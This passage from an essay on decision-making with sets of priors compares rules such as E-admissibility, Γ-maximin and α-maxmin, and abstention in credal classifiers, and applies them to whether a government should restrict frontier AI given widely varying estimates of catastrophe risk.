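More evidence can increase how often a set gives no verdict. With no evidence, the contamination set always gives a verdict, because every prior in it favours acting. If there is no danger, it gives no verdict in 29% of cases after the weaker test and in 32% after the original test. This is an improvement, because those cases would otherwise have been mistaken verdicts for acting, but it would count as a loss if sets were judged only by how often they give a verdict.

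Changing the threshold mostly shifts indecision between real and false dangers. At a threshold of 0.1%, the trimmed set leaves most false dangers and few real ones without a verdict. At 10%, the pattern reverses. An analyst who publishes a single rate of indecision for a set therefore needs to say which decision the rate applies to.

### Rules for choosing with a set

The unanimity rule is one of several in use. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main ones using a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. A person chooses among six bets, five of which matter here.

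| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, interval dominance, Γ-maximin |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.30 | Interval dominance |

Bet 5 is not the best under any prior in the set, so it fails Levi's test of E-admissibility. It passes the usual form of maximality because no single alternative is better under every prior. Interval dominance rejects a bet if its highest expected value across the priors is below another bet's lowest. Γ-maximin is another name for maximin expected utility, where Γ is the set of priors.

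Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility over maximality because of bet 5. Someone who chose bet 2 with 20% probability and bet 3 with 80% would expect 2.40 whether the coin landed heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 that bet 5 pays for certain. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible bet under every prior.

With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. If one prior in the set favours the restriction and another favours refraining, both rules permit both options. Interval dominance also agrees under the report's cost estimates, because the expected cost of the restriction falls as the probability of danger rises, while the expected cost of refraining increases. The restriction's highest expected cost and refraining's lowest both occur at the lower bound of the set, so comparing them means comparing the two options under the same prior.

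That agreement depends on how the analyst counts costs. Suppose the restriction costs 1 in every case and reduces the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 50, so that the threshold is 2%. For a set of 3–10%, the total expected cost runs from 2.5 to 6 with the restriction and from 3 to 10 without it. The restriction has the lower expected cost under every prior, but the ranges overlap, so interval dominance gives no verdict. If the analyst leaves out the 50 that a catastrophe would cost either way, the ranges no longer overlap. Maximality isn't affected, because it depends only on the difference in expected cost between the options.

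### Rules that always decide

Γ-maximin always gives a verdict on the restriction. Like Levi's worst-case tie-breaker, it recommends imposing the restriction once the upper bound passes about 1%, so in practice the highest admitted estimate determines the verdict. With the set of 0.38–25%, it would impose the restriction in 77% of the cases where there is no danger. Adding Yudkowsky's 95% raises that share to 99.7%. Adding or removing LeCun's estimate makes almost no difference.

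Troffaes notes another drawback of Γ-maximin, which is that it usually picks one option even for someone who knows nothing, so its verdict doesn't indicate how much she knows. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, a smaller set of priors leaves the same options or fewer, so greater knowledge shows up as a firmer recommendation. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld preferred E-admissibility to Γ-maximin for making a series of decisions.

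Γ-maximin has done well where data can shrink the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* applies a version of it to image classification and other tasks, and reports that it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance. The size of the set for each new case depends on how many similar cases the program saw in training. If it saw many, the set is small and the program acts almost as if it had a single forecast, although it still gives extra weight to costly outcomes. If it saw none, the set contains every possible probability and the program guards against the worst outcome. AI catastrophe is much closer to a case with no training examples.

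A less pessimistic alternative, α-maxmin, uses the weighted average of worst and best expected results that Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied to research budgets. (This α is a degree of pessimism and has no connection with the α-cut.) An analyst with α at 1 follows Γ-maximin, and an analyst with α at 0 looks only at the best result. For the restriction, with probabilities of *a* at the lower bound and *b* at the upper bound, she acts if

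(1 + 98α)*b* + (99 − 98α)*a* > 1.

At α = 0.5, this reduces to asking whether the arithmetic midpoint of the interval is above 1%. The compromise rarely changes the answer for a wide set. For 0.38–25%, the analyst acts unless α is below about 1.5%. For the full hull, she acts unless α is below about 0.04%, which means giving the best case more than 99.9% of the weight. With that hull, the worst expected cost of refraining is 94, while the expected cost of acting never exceeds 1, so even a slight weight on the worst case is enough to make her act. The degree of pessimism matters much only for a set with a low upper bound. With the two tournament medians, she acts unless α is below about 23%.

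### How often credal classifiers are undecided

Machine-learning researchers have measured indecision in credal classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, or classes, using a set of priors instead of a single one. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes one that works like a collection of ordinary classifiers and gives a single answer only if they all agree. With two classes, this is the unanimity rule.

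In *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, Corani and Zaffalon (2008) compared a credal classifier with naive Bayes, a standard classifier that uses one prior. They trained both programs on half of each of 18 public data sets and tested them on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with some values deleted. In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, Corani and Antonucci (2012) ran a similar comparison on 40 data sets with two more elaborate classifiers, which average many models and differ in how they weight them. The useful figure in each study is the single-prior program's accuracy on the cases that its credal counterpart left undecided.

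| Comparison | Undecided | Single-prior accuracy on decided cases | Single-prior accuracy on undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corani and Zaffalon, doubt about the prior | 9% | 83% | 48% |
| Corani and Zaffalon, doubt about the prior and the missing data | 67% | 92% | 74% |
| Corani and Antonucci, weights from Bayes' theorem | 6% | 83% | 52% |
| Corani and Antonucci, smoothed weights | 1% | 82% | 47% |

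When the set reflected doubt about the prior alone, the credal classifiers were rarely undecided, and they were undecided about the right cases. Many of the data sets have more than two classes, so an accuracy of about 50% there can still be better than chance. But Corani and Zaffalon also examined a two-class data set with only 67 training cases. The credal classifier was undecided about every case in which naive Bayes gave its answer a probability below 75%, and on those cases naive Bayes did no better than chance.

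In *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, Corani and Mignatti (2014) used expert opinion to build a set of priors for predicting where Alpine marmots dig burrows. They interviewed two scientists who had published on the species and a master's student who had helped to collect the data, and used the answers to bound how likely each feature of the landscape, such as slope or altitude, was to matter. They also built sets that represented near-total ignorance. On the cases that the credal method left undecided, averaging the models with a single prior gave almost random guesses.

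The second row of the table shows that a wide set can produce too few verdicts. Corani and Zaffalon let the program assume nothing about why some values were missing, so it had to allow for every way of filling them in. It was undecided two-thirds of the time, including in many cases that naive Bayes got right. When they deleted more values from one data set, the program reached a verdict in only about 1% of cases, although naive Bayes was right on 81% of the rest. Corani and Zaffalon call this excessive caution and recommend adding whatever is known about why the values are missing. The full hull of AI estimates has a similar fault, because it allows for every published view, however weak the case for it.

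Corani and Mignatti avoided a related problem by keeping their near-ignorance bounds at 5% and 95%. Bounds closer to 0 and 1 would have produced wide intervals even where the answer barely changed over most of the range, so the outermost priors would have caused the indecision almost by themselves.

A program can also give a single verdict more often than its evidence justifies. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) tested a classifier that uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from the branches of a decision tree. When the classifier used every branching point, it named a single class in 99.88% of cases, but its answers included the right class in only 81%. When it used only the end points of the branches, it left more room for ignorance, and its answers included the right class in 92% of cases.

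### Why the classifiers' success may not carry over

Credal classifiers learn from cases whose answers are known, and the prior matters less as the cases accumulate. Corani and Antonucci found that their first credal classifier tended to be undecided less often on larger data sets. Nobody has a collection of past AI catastrophes and near misses that could reduce the prior's influence in the same way.

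Corani and Zaffalon explain in a footnote that a credal classifier can pick out hard cases because the width of its interval depends on how many similar cases it was trained on. If the width were always the same, they write, an ordinary classifier could reproduce the results by answering only when its probability exceeded a threshold above one half.

If everyone uses the same likelihood ratio, a set of priors about AI danger keeps the same width in odds after every test result. For example, a set that extends a factor of 10 in odds on either side of 3% gives no verdict whenever an analyst who starts at 3% has a posterior between about 0.1% and 9.2%. She could get the same output by using only her own prior and declining to decide within that range. Other people's priors explain the width of the range, but the set doesn't show when one test result is harder to interpret than another. To show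 that, the analyst would also have to let people's likelihood ratios differ.

### What an undecided answer is worth

Corani and Antonucci illustrate the value of indecision with two doctors who must say whether a patient is healthy or ill. One gives a random diagnosis, and the other always says the patient could be either. If the hospital earns one unit for a correct diagnosis and half a unit for an answer that names both possibilities, it earns the same on average from each doctor. But its earnings from the second doctor never vary, so a hospital that dislikes risk should prefer her.

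*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) develops this into a score with an objective part and a part that depends on aversion to risk. Corani and Antonucci score an undecided answer between two classes at 0.65 or 0.8, where a correct single answer scores 1. Indecision therefore scores better than a guess that is right half the time, but whether it scores better than a guess that is right three times in four depends on which value the user picks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* likewise lets users choose how much precision to trade for accuracy.

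None of these scores is enough to determine how useful an undecided answer about AI is, because they count both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Corani and Antonucci say that comparing decided and undecided answers is still an open problem when some mistakes are worse than others. When missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the value of answering "it could be either" depends mainly on what people do next.

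If a government does nothing when there is no verdict, it acts only when the prior at the lower bound favours acting, as if it held the lowest admitted estimate. A government that uses Γ-maximin acts as if it held the highest. The table compares these two policies for the set of 0.38–25% with a third, in which the government uses a single prior of 3%. The last three columns give the expected cost of each policy if the danger has the probability shown.

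| Policy | Real dangers missed | False alarms | Cost at 0.38% | Cost at 3% | Cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict means refrain | 30% | 7% | 0.18 | 0.97 | 7.6 |
| Single prior of 3% | 6% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Γ-maximin | 0.3% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one of the three columns, so a government can't choose between them without some view about which prior is closest to the truth. Critics of sets can fairly say that the unanimity rule has only postponed the question. But its defenders are right that the analysis accurately shows that the choice depends on the prior, and that anyone who states a verdict without saying so hides that fact. Still, a government that files the report and does nothing has adopted the policy in the first row, and it should have to defend that choice as it would any other.

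A government could also choose at random. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) discusses random choice for cases where abstaining is impossible, such as when an employer must decide whether to call an applicant back. For the restriction, one such method picks the probability of acting that minimizes the largest expected loss relative to the better option. With the set of 0.38–25% and no further evidence, that probability is 97%. Few citizens would accept a lottery over a policy of this size, and the result is very close to that of Γ-maximin anyway.

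### Narrowing a set to get a verdict

An analyst who keeps getting no verdict may want to shrink the set, but wanting a verdict gives her no reason to cut one end rather than the other. Removing everything below 1% from the set of 0.38–25% leaves only priors above the threshold, which support the restriction, while removing everything above 1% leaves only priors below it, which support refraining.

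She might prefer the smaller cut. In odds, she has to raise the lower bound by a factor of 2.6 to get a verdict for acting, and lower the upper bound by a factor of 33 to get one for refraining. But that comparison measures only how far each bound is from the threshold, not whether 0.38% or 25% is unreasonable. If the costs were different and the threshold was 10%, lowering the upper bound would be the smaller cut.

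Narrowing the set is legitimate if the reason for it would apply equally well had the verdict been the opposite. For example, a forecaster may have answered a different question, assumed the restriction would be adopted, or relied on a mistaken argument. An analyst can correct such problems before she works out how that affects the verdict, and a reader can check whether she applied the same standard to the low and high estimates.

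She could also set the width openly as a matter of policy. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies programs that can decline to choose between two classes, and it determines when they abstain by the error rate allowed within each class instead of by priors. Suppose a government using the original safety test will tolerate missing 1% of real dangers and restricting AI needlessly in 5% of the other cases. It should then give no verdict for likelihood ratios between about 1/14 and 3.6, which would leave 35% of real dangers and 58% of the other cases undecided.

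With an action threshold of 1%, an analyst would get that band from a set of priors from 0.28% to 12.5%. The government has chosen those numbers for their consequences, so it shouldn't present them as the range of reasonable opinion. The approach also requires known error rates, which exist for medical tests but not for tests of AI danger. Its advantage is that people who disagree about the prior could still agree on which mistakes to tolerate.

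### Asking only what the decision needs

Some sets are wide because nobody has asked the experts enough questions. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Destercke, in *Elicitation for decision problems under severe uncertainties*, propose a way to ask only the questions that could affect the decision. The analyst works out which options maximality still permits given what the expert has already said. For each possible question, she calculates the range of answers consistent with the earlier ones. She then asks the question whose most informative answer would rule out the most options, and repeats the process.

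In their example, an investor chooses among six funds whose returns depend on whether inflation is low, moderate or high. The expert first says that low inflation is at least as probable as either of the others, which rules out two funds. The analyst can now ask for a minimum probability of each level of inflation. No consistent answer about low inflation would rule out another fund, while an answer about moderate inflation could rule out one and an answer about high inflation could rule out two. She therefore asks about high inflation first. The expert says at least 20%, which rules out one fund. She then asks about moderate inflation and again hears at least 20%, which rules out none. Asking about low inflation still couldn't rule out a fund, so she stops with three permitted.

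The method saves the expert's time but may not produce a verdict. If the expert's opinion is compatible with three choices, further questions from the list won't reduce them to one, and the analyst has no grounds for inventing a more precise answer.

To apply the method to the restriction on frontier AI, the analyst should ask whether an expert can rule out every probability below the 1% threshold, or every probability above it. If she can do neither, her indecision is genuine. If she accepts anything from 0.5% to 5%, moving her upper limit to 4% or 6% would not affect this decision. Surveys could easily add the same question. The lower quartile of the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 is exactly 1%, and a respondent who typed "1" may have meant 0.6% or 1.4%, which support opposite decisions.

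Better questions can't remove a disagreement between people who have already thought about the threshold and reached opposite conclusions. A superforecaster who is confident that the danger is below 1% and a safety researcher who is confident that it is above 1% would both answer immediately, and the set containing their two estimates would still have values on both sides of the threshold.
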